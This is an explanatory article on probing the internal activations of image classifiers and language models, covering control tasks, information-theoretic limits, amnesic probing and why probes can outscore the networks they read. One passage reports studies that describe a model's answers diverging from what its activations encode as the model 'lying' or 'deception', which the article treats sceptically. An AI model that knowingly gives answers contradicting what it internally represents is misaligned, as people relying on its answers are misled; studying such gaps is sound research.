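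Control tasks don't transfer directly to image classifiers, because a photograph, unlike a word, usually appears only once in a dataset. Researchers have to find some other attribute that recurs and that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example from language models. Its probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Success was more common for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. A second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect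 ranking scores 1.

A similar control for animal photographs might assign a random class to each camera or video the images came from. High accuracy on held-out images would then show that a probe can identify an image's source and could be using it as a shortcut.

### Activations cannot contain more information than the input

Every baseline so far compares how well a probe does in different conditions. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this comparison is pointless for measuring how much information the activations contain, because that amount is known in advance.

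Let *T* be the label, *S* the input sentence and *R* the activations that a network computes from it. By the data processing inequality,

*I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*)

Now assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. In principle, someone could then work backwards from *R* to *S*. This is also a form of processing, so

*I*(*T*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*)

Both can hold only if the two quantities are equal. The activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

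This proof does not depend on what the network learned, so it also applies to a network with random weights, provided that different inputs still give different activations. If some inputs share the same activations, as can happen in an image classifier that pools its values, the activations contain less information than the pixels. A perfect probe with unlimited data would therefore score at least as well on the pixels as on any layer.

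From this, Pimentel and colleagues argued, in reply to Hewitt and Liang, that in terms of information there is no difference between a representation that encodes linguistic structure and a probe that has learned the task. They concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, despite the usual advice to keep probes simple, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information. They also objected to choosing probes for their selectivity. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores the label of every word in the training set, so this favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language includes having memorised a great many words.

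Their own experiments show where the argument stops applying to real probes. They estimated how much information the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, contain about parts of speech in eleven languages, and did the same for fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much of this information as fastText's vectors, since they also determine which word is present. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of the eleven languages. In English it was higher by 4.4% of the total uncertainty about the tag, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2%. Where BERT's estimate was lower, the reason was that the probes had limited data and the information in its activations was harder for them to extract, not that the activations contained less of it.

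Ease of extraction is also the best answer to the objection. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract than it is from a plain sequence of words, and they recommend that future work define this more rigorously. The idea is fairly concrete for a linear probe, where it means that a single set of weighted sums is enough to tell the classes apart. The next layer also starts by computing weighted sums, so it can extract a linearly separable class in one step, while extracting the same class from the pixels may take many. The probe's score is informative because the probe is limited, since an unlimited probe would score nearly the same wherever it was applied.

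Message length is another way, besides linear separability, to make ease of extraction precise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how long a message someone would need to send all the labels to a person who already has the activations, including the description of the probe. Two probes with the same accuracy can differ greatly on this measure, because a list of thousands of memorised words takes a much longer message than a simple rule. According to the paper, this measure also avoids the tuning of probe settings that selectivity requires.

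These measures all concern what some later computation could do with the activations. Whether the network's own readout does it is a separate matter.

### Properties that a network never needed

One way to test whether a network uses the properties a probe can separate is to train it on a task in which some property is useless, and then probe for that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a network choose an answer. They trained one network on these pairs and a second on the same number of pairs without this restriction.

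They then probed both networks for tense, using ordinary sentences in the past and the present. In one design, based on averaged LSTM activations, the probe scored 82.8% on the network whose training task did not require tense and 82.9% on the other, where guessing would score 50%. They repeated the comparison for whether the subject was singular or plural, for whether the object was, and with three other network designs. Across all twelve comparisons, the probe scored at most 2.6 points lower on the network whose task did not require the property, and sometimes it scored higher. The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the exact figures would differ for linear probes. The probes' memorising words cannot explain the result, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not occur in the probes' training sentences.

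Much of the separation came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been produced by earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full task, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same network design. A comparison with a fully untrained network would have shown the whole gain as an effect of training, but not that most of it came from training on a different task. In another experiment, with artificial data, probes detected a property in the networks with accuracy well above chance even when that property was random noise with respect to the task.

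The filtered data show that tense could not have been useful during training. Tense might still affect the network's answers afterwards, since a network that had only seen the past tense might react to a verb in the present. But the filtered data do show that a probe can find a feature the network did not need.

The property in that study was incidental to the network's task, whereas an image classifier must distinguish its classes somehow to answer correctly. Even so, probing for those classes can miss much of what a network has learned, as *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) showed with two copies of LeNet, a small image classifier. Both learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. One started from the weights of a LeNet that could already recognise all ten digits, and the other from random weights.

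When Vu and colleagues probed every layer for whether a digit was even or odd, the two networks gave similar results. When they probed for the ten digits, the classes were clearly more separable in the network that had learned the digits first. In its last layer, images of the same digit formed distinct clusters, which were much less pronounced in the other network.

It isn't entirely clear which labels the even/odd probes used. A figure caption calls them "the predicted labels", while the text refers to the networks' even/odd labels. If they were the networks' own answers, these were prediction probes, not true-label probes. The difference probably has little effect on the result, because small networks of this kind usually make few mistakes on handwritten digits.

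Two networks can therefore have equal probe accuracy on the task's own classes but quite different activations. Vu and colleagues found the difference because the dataset happened to include the digit labels. In most cases a researcher would not know which finer classes to look for. The digit probes also don't show whether the first network identifies the digit before classifying it as even or odd. Vu and colleagues expected that it did, but they warn that a network need not use every pattern in its activations.

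### Removing the parts of an image that a probe finds informative

A more direct test is to remove what the probe identifies and see whether the network's answers get worse. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) did this with image patches in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. A vision transformer keeps a separate activation, called an image token, for each patch. It also has a class token, which gathers information from the image tokens. The final layer computes the answer from the class token alone.

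The researchers trained a separate true-label probe for every token position at every layer of the transformer ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. They compared the probes with a method that needs no training, which multiplies an image token's activation by the weight matrix that the network's final layer applies to the class token. At some inner layers, the probes generally identified the correct class more accurately than this method did. This doesn't show that the probes were more accurate than the network itself.

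The researchers then ranked each image's tokens by how clearly the probe could identify the correct class from them. They removed the tokens one at a time and recorded the network's accuracy after each removal, once starting with the lowest-ranked tokens and once with the highest-ranked. If the network relied on the same information as the probe, its accuracy would be expected to fall quickly when the highest-ranked tokens were removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked were. But the probe's scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the network's decision.

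Some tokens did matter more than others. Vilas and colleagues also ranked them by an importance score derived from the network's weights. Average accuracy over the whole removal process was 83.6% when they removed the least important tokens first and 41.3% when they removed the most important first. They could remove up to 60% of the tokens, starting with the least important, without reducing the network's accuracy.

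This comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probe's score describes only the patch, while the importance score takes into account how information travels to the answer. The importance score estimates how much the class token would gain from attending more to a given patch. A probe might also identify the class from 20 patches that all show the same cat, and removing any one of them would then make little difference, although the network relies on the cat. The experiment does show that how easily a class can be read from part of the network is a poor guide to that part's influence on the answer.

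Another result from Vilas and colleagues supports the same point without trained probes. When they applied the final layer's weights to the image tokens of the last block, the correct class scored highest for at least one token in 95.6% of images, while the network's own accuracy was 81.7%. So for some images that the network misclassified, the final layer could have read the correct class from a token it does not use. The 95.6% is generous, since it counts an image if any one of its many tokens is right, and the network has no way to identify that token.

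### Removing a property from the activations

Taking out patches removes everything those patches contain. Amnesic probing aims to be more selective by deleting a single property from the activations and leaving everything else in place. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property and finds the direction *w* along which it separates the classes. If *w* has length 1, then

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

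is the activation with that direction removed. The researcher repeats this with new probes until none can find the property, feeds the result into the rest of the network, and checks whether the answers change. If they do, the network appears to have been using the property.

The probe's direction may also reflect properties other than the one it was trained to detect. Suppose an activation has two values. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 1 for photographs taken indoors and −1 for photographs taken outdoors. The readout uses only the first value, so whether a photograph was taken indoors or outdoors has no effect on the network's answers. In the training photographs, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so a probe for "indoors" may put some weight on the first value too. Suppose its weights are *w* = (0.6, 0.8).

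| | Activation | Probe's score | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Dog indoors | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | (−1.12, 0.84) |
| Cat outdoors | (1, −1) | −0.2 | (1.12, −0.84) |
| Dog outdoors | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | (−0.16, 0.12) |

The probe classifies all four photographs correctly, because its score is positive for both indoor ones and negative for both outdoor ones. But removing the probe's direction shrinks the value that marks an indoor cat from 1 to 0.16, so a little noise is enough to make the network classify the cat as a dog. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had been using the setting, even though the probe's accuracy was perfect.

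Removal can also miss a property that the network uses. If a layer encodes the property in the XOR arrangement, a linear probe finds no direction to remove, but the next layer can still compute the property and use it. Unchanged answers therefore don't prove that the network didn't use it.

Any removal also does some general damage, so it needs its own control. *Calibrated concept profiles* includes an experiment with such a control. For each Python construct, Wilam identified the 5% of the model's neurons (single activation values inside its layers) that responded most strongly to it. He set them to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token where the construct's grammar dictates that token. He then did the same with random sets of the same number of neurons. The experiment covered 16 constructs at three of the checkpoints where he had also trained probes.

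| Text seen in training | Median probe accuracy (164 constructs) | Median extra loss from removing the construct's neurons (16 constructs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion tokens | 99.8% | 0.06 |
| 83.9 billion tokens | 99.9% | 0.25 |
| 2,034 billion tokens | 99.9% | 0.40 |

The extra loss is the increase in loss beyond what removing a random set of neurons caused. An increase of 0.06 lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct token by about 6%, and an increase of 0.40 lowers it by about a third. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for the last one runs from 0.10 to 0.70. The probes were also not used to choose the neurons, so the two columns do not describe exactly the same part of the model. Still, after the first 1,000 steps of training, the probes separated the constructs almost perfectly, even though removing the neurons that responded to those constructs caused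 very little extra loss. That extra loss grew several times larger over the rest of training, while the accuracy of the probes stayed the same.

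## What does it mean when a true-label probe is more accurate than the network?

A true-label probe sometimes gives more correct answers than the network whose activations it reads. This can happen because the probe is trained on the correct answers rather than the network's answers. Most published cases involve language models, and papers often take them as evidence that a model knows more than its answers show. But the probe also learned from labelled examples of the task, which the network may never have been trained on.

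At the last layer, a gap should come as no surprise. An image classifier's final layer is itself one of the linear classifiers that fitting a probe could produce. So if *N* is the network's accuracy and *A*\* is again the best linear accuracy on that layer, then

*N* ≤ *A*\*

The probe and the network are equally accurate only if no other weights do better on the data than the network's own. The same holds for a language model choosing among the letters A to E, since it computes each letter's score as a weighted sum of its final activations. The model's weights were trained to predict text of every kind, while a probe's weights are trained on a single dataset.

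The size of the gap doesn't show how often the probe and the network differ. At any layer,

probe's accuracy − network's accuracy = *g* − *l*

where *g* is the share of examples that only the probe gets right and *l* is the share that only the network gets right. A gap of 2 points could mean that the probe corrects 2% of the answers and spoils none, or that it corrects 12% and spoils 10%.

### Competing explanations and their predictions

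One explanation is that the network separates the classes internally, but its readout doesn't use that separation correctly. Suppose a network computes a score of 3 for every cat and 1 for every dog, and answers "cat" whenever the score is positive. It calls every animal a cat, although a threshold of 2 would classify them all correctly. If this explanation is right, a small change to the readout should fix the network, and finding that change should require few labels.

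The prompt or the answer format may also lower the network's measured accuracy. A language model may reply in a form that the scoring program cannot recognise, or its answer may depend on how the question is worded. In that case, rewording the prompt, adding worked examples or restricting the permitted answers should close the gap between the probe and the network without changing the weights.

The probe may instead have learned something from its labels that the network never computed. It may have learned to do the task itself, or it may have learned a regularity of the dataset, such as a type of question whose answer is usually "none of the above". In either case, the accuracy gap between the probe and the network should shrink when the probe is trained on fewer labels. If the probe learned a regularity, the gap should also disappear on data without it. If that regularity is visible in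 the wording, a classifier that sees only the text should do about as well as the probe.

More than one of these can be true at once, so a good experiment measures how much of the gap each accounts for.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured this for a simple logic task. They gave language models premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and half contained a single edit, such as a negation, that made them invalid. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. A linear probe on its activations, trained to predict whether the conclusion was valid, scored 89.8%. The problems followed 30 patterns of proof, and the researchers always tested the probe on a pattern missing from its training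 data.

The model's margin is its score for YES minus its score for NO. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is positive. The margin was positive for all 1,200 conclusions and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, was 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe.

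Moving the threshold from zero to a value fitted on the other proof patterns raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Placing it at the median margin worked equally well, and that requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. The badly placed threshold therefore accounts for 31 of the 39.8 percentage points between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

The prompt affects where the margins lie relative to the threshold. Adding four worked examples moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, while the AUC hardly changed. Here the readout explanation and the prompt explanation describe the same fault, which is that the margins were offset from the threshold. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its accuracy to 90.2%, but reasoning adds computation, so this doesn't show that the answer was present beforehand.

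| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's only problem was format. In 113 of its 1,200 free answers it wrote neither YES nor NO, and forcing it to choose removed the loss in accuracy. The 4B model had neither fault, but the probe was still slightly more accurate, at 95.0%. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 conclusions that the model misjudged, and wrong on about 30 that the model judged correctly.

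Some of the probe's success did not depend on logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which made it impossible to check validity, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. Invalid conclusions often sound less plausible, and a probe can learn this from its labels. The premises mattered more when the edit only swapped the roles in a sentence and kept its words, with an AUC of 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

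A second task ruled out such cues. An ant moved around a grid, and the model had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct. On paths of four to six steps, the probe's AUC was only 0.581 after training on 1,600 labelled examples, and the margin's was 0.538. Training on the labels did not enable a linear probe to follow the path when the model had not. On paths of two or three steps, the AUC was 0.704 for the probe and 0.587 for the margin.

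### A readout that does not suit the activations

If the probe and the network learned from the same labels, the labels cannot explain a gap in their accuracy. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Two Speeds of Learning* while studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on test data only much later. At many points in training, they fitted a regularised linear probe to the activations just before the network's last layer, using the network's own split of training and test data. If the probe does better than the network on the test data, the last layer's weights are making poor use of the activations.

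In one earlier demonstration of grokking, on handwritten digits, the network was trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and started with weights more than four times their usual size. Before its test accuracy rose, the gap between its training and test accuracy was much larger than the probe's, so the final layer's weights were overfitted. But the probe's accuracy was falling in the same period, so the activations were getting worse too. Neither the larger gap nor the fall in probe accuracy appeared under ordinary training.

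Chou and colleagues also studied networks trained on partly wrong labels. The probe predicted the clean labels more accurately than the network did, for both training and test images. This difference isolates the effect of the network's readout only if the probe is trained on the same partly wrong labels, because clean labels would give it corrections that the network never received.

A readout can also fit its training data well and fail on other data. In the earlier example, the activation has one value for the animal (1 for cats, −1 for dogs) and one for the setting (1 indoors, −1 outdoors). Suppose the network adds the first value to twice the second and answers "cat" if the result is positive. If 95% of the cats in the training data are indoors and 95% of the dogs are outdoors, the network is right on 95% of that data. But it gets every outdoor cat and every indoor dog wrong, so it scores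 50% on a set in which all four combinations are equally common. A probe trained on that balanced set can ignore the second value and score 100%.

Deep Feature Reweighting uses this to repair a network by retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set. Its premise is that the network has already learned the features that matter. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes the case for the method. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it can improve accuracy on the groups where the network does worst, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

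In the cat example, the network's activations already encoded the animal, but nothing in its weights gave that feature priority over the other available one. The probe learned to use the animal feature because it was trained on balanced labels.

### Recoverable and known

Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, make a stronger claim about what a gap proves. Their method, PROBE-KD, trains a probe on a large language model's activations, then trains a smaller model on the probe's answers. The large model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with five worked examples in the prompt. They joined the activations from all 28 layers into one list of 100,352 values and trained both a linear probe and an MLP on it. The MLP, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units, is not a linear probe.

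| | Model's own answers | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra, five choices) | 44.7% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 89.7% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 71.4% | 70.1% | 73.5% |

The introduction says the MLP was 52% accurate on AQuA-RAT and the model 45%, but the results table gives 50.3% for the MLP. The linear probe was about as accurate as the MLP on that dataset. On the other three datasets it was at most 0.6 points more accurate than the model, and on MMLU it was less accurate.

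Brown and Russell argue that the gap on AQuA-RAT "would be impossible" if the correct answer were not recoverable from the activations, because the probe never receives the question as input. They add that the labels are used only to find the best projection from activations to answers.

The first part is true in a weak sense. A probe that beats guessing on held-out questions must be using something in the activations that is related to the answer. But the activations can contain this even if the model has made no progress towards solving the problem. Pimentel and colleagues argue that even a network with random weights can preserve all the information in its input. An algebra problem determines its own answer, so the activations of such a network could determine the answer too.

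A probe can be more accurate than the model without solving the problems the model gets wrong. Suppose the model gets 450 of 1,000 questions right, and 60 of the questions it gets wrong are of one type, for which the correct choice is always E. A probe that answers E whenever it detects this type, and copies the model everywhere else, scores 51% to the model's 45%. The activations only have to encode the type of question, because the probe can learn from its training labels that the answer is E.

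Finding a projection can involve more than the second part of the argument implies. A linear probe with five outputs and 100,352 inputs has more than 500,000 adjustable weights, and Brown and Russell trained it on about 2,000 questions. By Cover's count, such a probe could fit any labelling of those questions if their activations are in general position. Training had to use the labels to select one projection from an enormous number, and a projection can also implement a rule such as "this type of question means E".

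An answer is recoverable if a classifier trained with labels can obtain it from the activations. Saying that the network knows the answer is a stronger claim, because it means the network's own computation had already distinguished the correct answer from the others before anyone supplied labels. The threshold experiment supports this stronger claim for Qwen3-0.6B, because the margin ranked the conclusions without any training, but the AQuA-RAT gap alone doesn't support it. As Brown and Russell say, the distinction matters little for their purpose, because they only need the probe's answers to be good teaching material.

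The same caution applies to *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images of documents. For all three models and every task, the best linear probe was more accurate than the model's responses. The paper concludes that the models cannot fully express their internal representations. But the probes had learned from labels for each task, and choosing the best of many layers tends to overstate a probe's accuracy.

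### Factual questions

Facts are a better test of what labels can teach, because learning who wrote one book doesn't reveal who wrote another. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of getting answers from the language models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They queried each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and they trained a linear probe on the model's last layer to judge whether a given answer was correct.

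| | BoolQ (yes/no questions) | SciQ (science exams) | CREAK (true or false statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, queried | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J, queried | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

The probe was more accurate than the model every time. Earlier work had sometimes described such a gap as the model "lying". Liu and colleagues used the term "deception", without implying intent, only for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. CREAK was the only dataset with a significant number of these. More often, either the probe or the model was unsure. The probes' confidence also matched their accuracy better than the models' did.

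On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Averaging their probabilities with a fitted weight raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, above either alone, so the model's answers contained information that the probe had not captured. The largest gap, on CREAK, is the hardest to interpret because the queried models scored only about 50%, and Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and thought that better ones probably existed.

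In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) took a set of correct and incorrect answers to each question and measured the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which a score ranked the correct answer higher. They defined a model as having hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations does better on this measure, by a significant margin, than every score computed from its output probabilities.

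Researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking the answers by this probability put the correct answer above the incorrect one in 3 of 8 pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked 5 pairs correctly, and a linear probe ranked all 8 correctly.

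Across all questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based method's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

A badly placed threshold cannot explain these results, because adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank. The way the researchers trained the probe also makes it unlikely that it merely learned to prefer likely answers. They mostly used questions the model could answer, with its top answer as the correct example and a less typical sample as the incorrect one. A probe that relied on likelihood would have given low ranks to answers the model never sampled. The probe could still have learned general hints, such as that spouses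 often have names from the same language.

The question format explains part of the gap. Asking the model to verify an answer always worked better than using the probability of generating it, and this accounts for the small gap in Llama. Choosing among the 1,000 samples with the probe raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer whenever it was missing from the samples, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

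Detecting an error is easier than finding the right answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, researchers inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Linear probes detected the insertion with an AUC above 0.98 in all five models. But they could not predict which insertions would change the model's final answer from right to wrong (AUC 0.47–0.53). When the models recalculated the affected step, the probes flagged 32–39% of problems instead of 96–100%, but the models' answers became no more accurate. The probes excelled at a task the network was not performing, so their accuracy is not comparable with the network's accuracy on the arithmetic.

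### Probes trained on whether the network was right

Another kind of probe is trained to predict whether the network's own answer is right or wrong, rather than the class. In a two-class task, this is equivalent to predicting the true label, because a wrong answer leaves only one alternative.

For example, a network classifies 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs and gets 900 right. A correctness probe gives these results:

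| | Probe marks the answer "right" | Probe marks the answer "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Network was right | 880 | 20 |
| Network was wrong | 40 | 60 |

The probe's accuracy is (880 + 60) / 1,000, or 94%. If we flip every answer that it marks "wrong", the 880 correct answers in the first column stay correct and the 60 wrong ones in the second become correct. The other 20 correct answers become wrong, and the other 40 wrong answers stay wrong. The accuracy of the resulting answers is also 94%. The two accuracies match for any numbers in the table, because each final answer is correct exactly when the probe judged the original answer correctly.

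If a network is 90% accurate, a correctness probe with 94% accuracy therefore amounts to a classifier that is 4 points better than the network. The baseline for the probe is the network's own accuracy, since a probe that always predicts "right" already scores 90%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the correctness probe and the true-label probe are the same, because the model always answered YES and so was right exactly when the conclusion was valid. Flipping the answers that the probe marked "wrong" would raise the model's accuracy from 50% to 89.8%.

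Although the answers are equivalent, a linear probe may find one more easily than the other. The network is right when its answer matches the true label, which is the XOR arrangement again. The network's answer and the true label could each be linearly separable in the activations while their match is not. So a linear correctness probe can fail even if a linear true-label probe would be more accurate than the network.

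With ten classes, knowing that an answer is wrong still leaves nine possible classes. If the network and the correctness probe had the same results as above, replacing each of the 80 answers marked "wrong" with a random choice from the other nine classes would correct only about 7 of the 60 that were wrong. It would also make the other 20 wrong, so accuracy would fall from 90% to about 88.7%.

In *Probing Network Decisions*, Joung, Lee and Choi (2025) trained correctness probes on ten-class image classifiers. The probes had three layers, so they were not linear.

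| | Always saying "right" | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.50% | 98.60% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.86% | 92.30% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 79.63% | 84.10% |

For a fourth dataset, the paper gives conflicting figures for the classifier's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the probe beat this baseline. Even where the probe does better, it may add little to the network's own output. For images that the probe marked "wrong", the classifier's top probability was lower and its probabilities were more evenly spread. Joung and colleagues concluded that the probe detects the classifier's uncertainty. The output probabilities already express much of that uncertainty.

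### Controls that separate the explanations

The comparison is fairer when the network is also trained on the probe's labelled examples. When Brown and Russell fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AQuA-RAT, its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 52.3%, higher than either probe's. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, which then beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. A network that catches up may have learned the task, a regularity of the data or only the answer format, so the result doesn't decide between the explanations. It does show that training on the labels can add at least as much accuracy as the probe's lead. Fitting a single threshold is more informative because it changes less. It cannot teach a model logic, so the 31 points it added for Qwen3-0.6B must come from distinctions the model had already made.

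Testing a probe on new data can show whether it relies on a regularity specific to its training set, but not whether it relies on one that the new data shares. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, probes trained on four types of inserted error detected the fifth with an AUC above 0.91 in every case. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict whether these were correct. When correctness was labelled by keyword matching, the probes reached an AUC of 0.856 on new problems, while a classifier using ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, reached 0.870. With more careful labels from two stronger language models, a classifier using the visible features beat the probe by 12 to 13 points on answers from the 4B model. Many of the wrong answers were unfinished fragments, which can be recognised without the activations.

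Transfer tests therefore need to be run alongside text-only classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict which external capabilities a request calls for. It compares them with classifiers given only the words or a general-purpose embedding of the request, and tests both on requests with misleading wording, where a probe that relies on surface cues should fail.

Training a probe on very few labels limits what it can learn from them, as Zhang and Bowman's grammar probes showed. If the probe is still more accurate than the network with only a few dozen labels, it probably did not learn the task from them. If it is no longer more accurate, it may have needed the extra labels to learn the task, or a linear probe on thousands of values may need many examples just to find a separation that is already there.

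Finally, a second classifier can be trained on the same labels as the probe, but using only the network's output probabilities. If it does as well as the probe, the output already contains what the probe found. *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes* (Chen, Navrátil and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for a CIFAR-10 image classifier. Linear probes were trained on the true labels at 17 points in the network, and another classifier was trained on the probes' outputs to predict whether the network was right. An otherwise identical classifier was given only the network's ten output probabilities. Both had an AUC of 0.91, so using the inner layers did not improve the prediction.

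The result changed when Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the training labels with wrong ones. The network's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.4%, and the classifier with access to the probes scored 0.88, against 0.80 for the one without. The wrong labels may have damaged the readout more than the earlier layers, as in the experiments by Chou and colleagues. But the probes had also learned the ten classes from another 10,000 images, which the other classifier could use only to reinterpret the network's output.

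## Can a probe trained on the network's predictions be more accurate than the network?

A prediction probe can be more accurate than the network that supplied its labels. Its labels repeat the network's mistakes, so it cannot learn the right answers from them as a true-label probe can. But it is still more accurate when the network's mistakes that it avoids outnumber the new mistakes it makes. The strong form of the argument, that the probe can never be more accurate, is therefore false in general, though it holds when the probe copies the network perfectly.

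### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

Let *A* be the network's accuracy. Let *r* be the share of the network's correct answers that the probe repeats, and *w* the share of the network's errors on which the probe gives the true label. Then

probe's accuracy = *Ar* + (1 − *A*)*w*

The probe is more accurate than the network exactly when

(1 − *A*)*w* > *A*(1 − *r*)

The left side is the share of all examples where the probe is right and the network is wrong, and the right side is the share where the network is right and the probe is wrong.

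If a two-class network has 80% accuracy and a probe repeats 97% of its correct answers, the probe gets the other 3% wrong, which is 0.8 × 0.03 = 2.4% of all examples. To match the network's accuracy, the probe has to correct the network on another 2.4% of examples, which is 12% of the network's errors.

| Share of errors corrected (*w*) | Probe's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.6% | 96.6% |
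| 12% | 80.0% | 95.2% |
| 30% | 83.6% | 91.6% |

With two classes, the probe either corrects or repeats each of the network's errors, so agreement falls as *w* rises. With more classes, the probe can also replace one wrong answer with another, which lowers agreement without changing accuracy.

A more accurate network is harder for the probe to beat. If the probe still repeats 97% of the network's correct answers, it has to correct more than 27% of the errors to be more accurate than a network with 90% accuracy. With a network at 98% accuracy, the probe would be less accurate even if it corrected every error.

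Agreement also limits how far the two accuracies can differ. Wherever the probe and the network give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only the examples on which they disagree can separate them:

|probe's accuracy − *A*| ≤ 1 − agreement

In the last row of the table, the difference is 3.6 points and the limit is 8.4. At 99% agreement, the probe can be at most one point more accurate than the network, and at 100% the two accuracies are equal.

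### Which errors a linear probe copies

Suppose each activation is a single number, spread evenly between 1 and 3 for cats and between −3 and −1 for dogs. The two classes are equally common. A linear probe's boundary is then a threshold, and any threshold between −1 and 1 classifies every animal correctly.

One network answers "dog" for every cat below 1.8 and is otherwise right. It gets 40% of the cats wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. A threshold of 1.8 reproduces all its answers, and a prediction probe trained on enough examples will find a threshold very close to that. The probe will be about 80% accurate and will agree with the network on about 100% of examples.

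Another network misclassifies the cats between 1.8 and 2.2 and the dogs between −2.2 and −1.8. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its errors lie in the middle of each class, so no single threshold can separate them from the correct predictions. To reproduce the errors on cats, the probe would need a threshold of 2.2, and it would then also misclassify the cats between 1 and 1.8, which are twice as numerous. The data are symmetric, so minimising the cross-entropy puts the threshold at 0. The probe is then 100% accurate and agrees with the network on 80% of the examples, even though it was trained only on the network's predictions.

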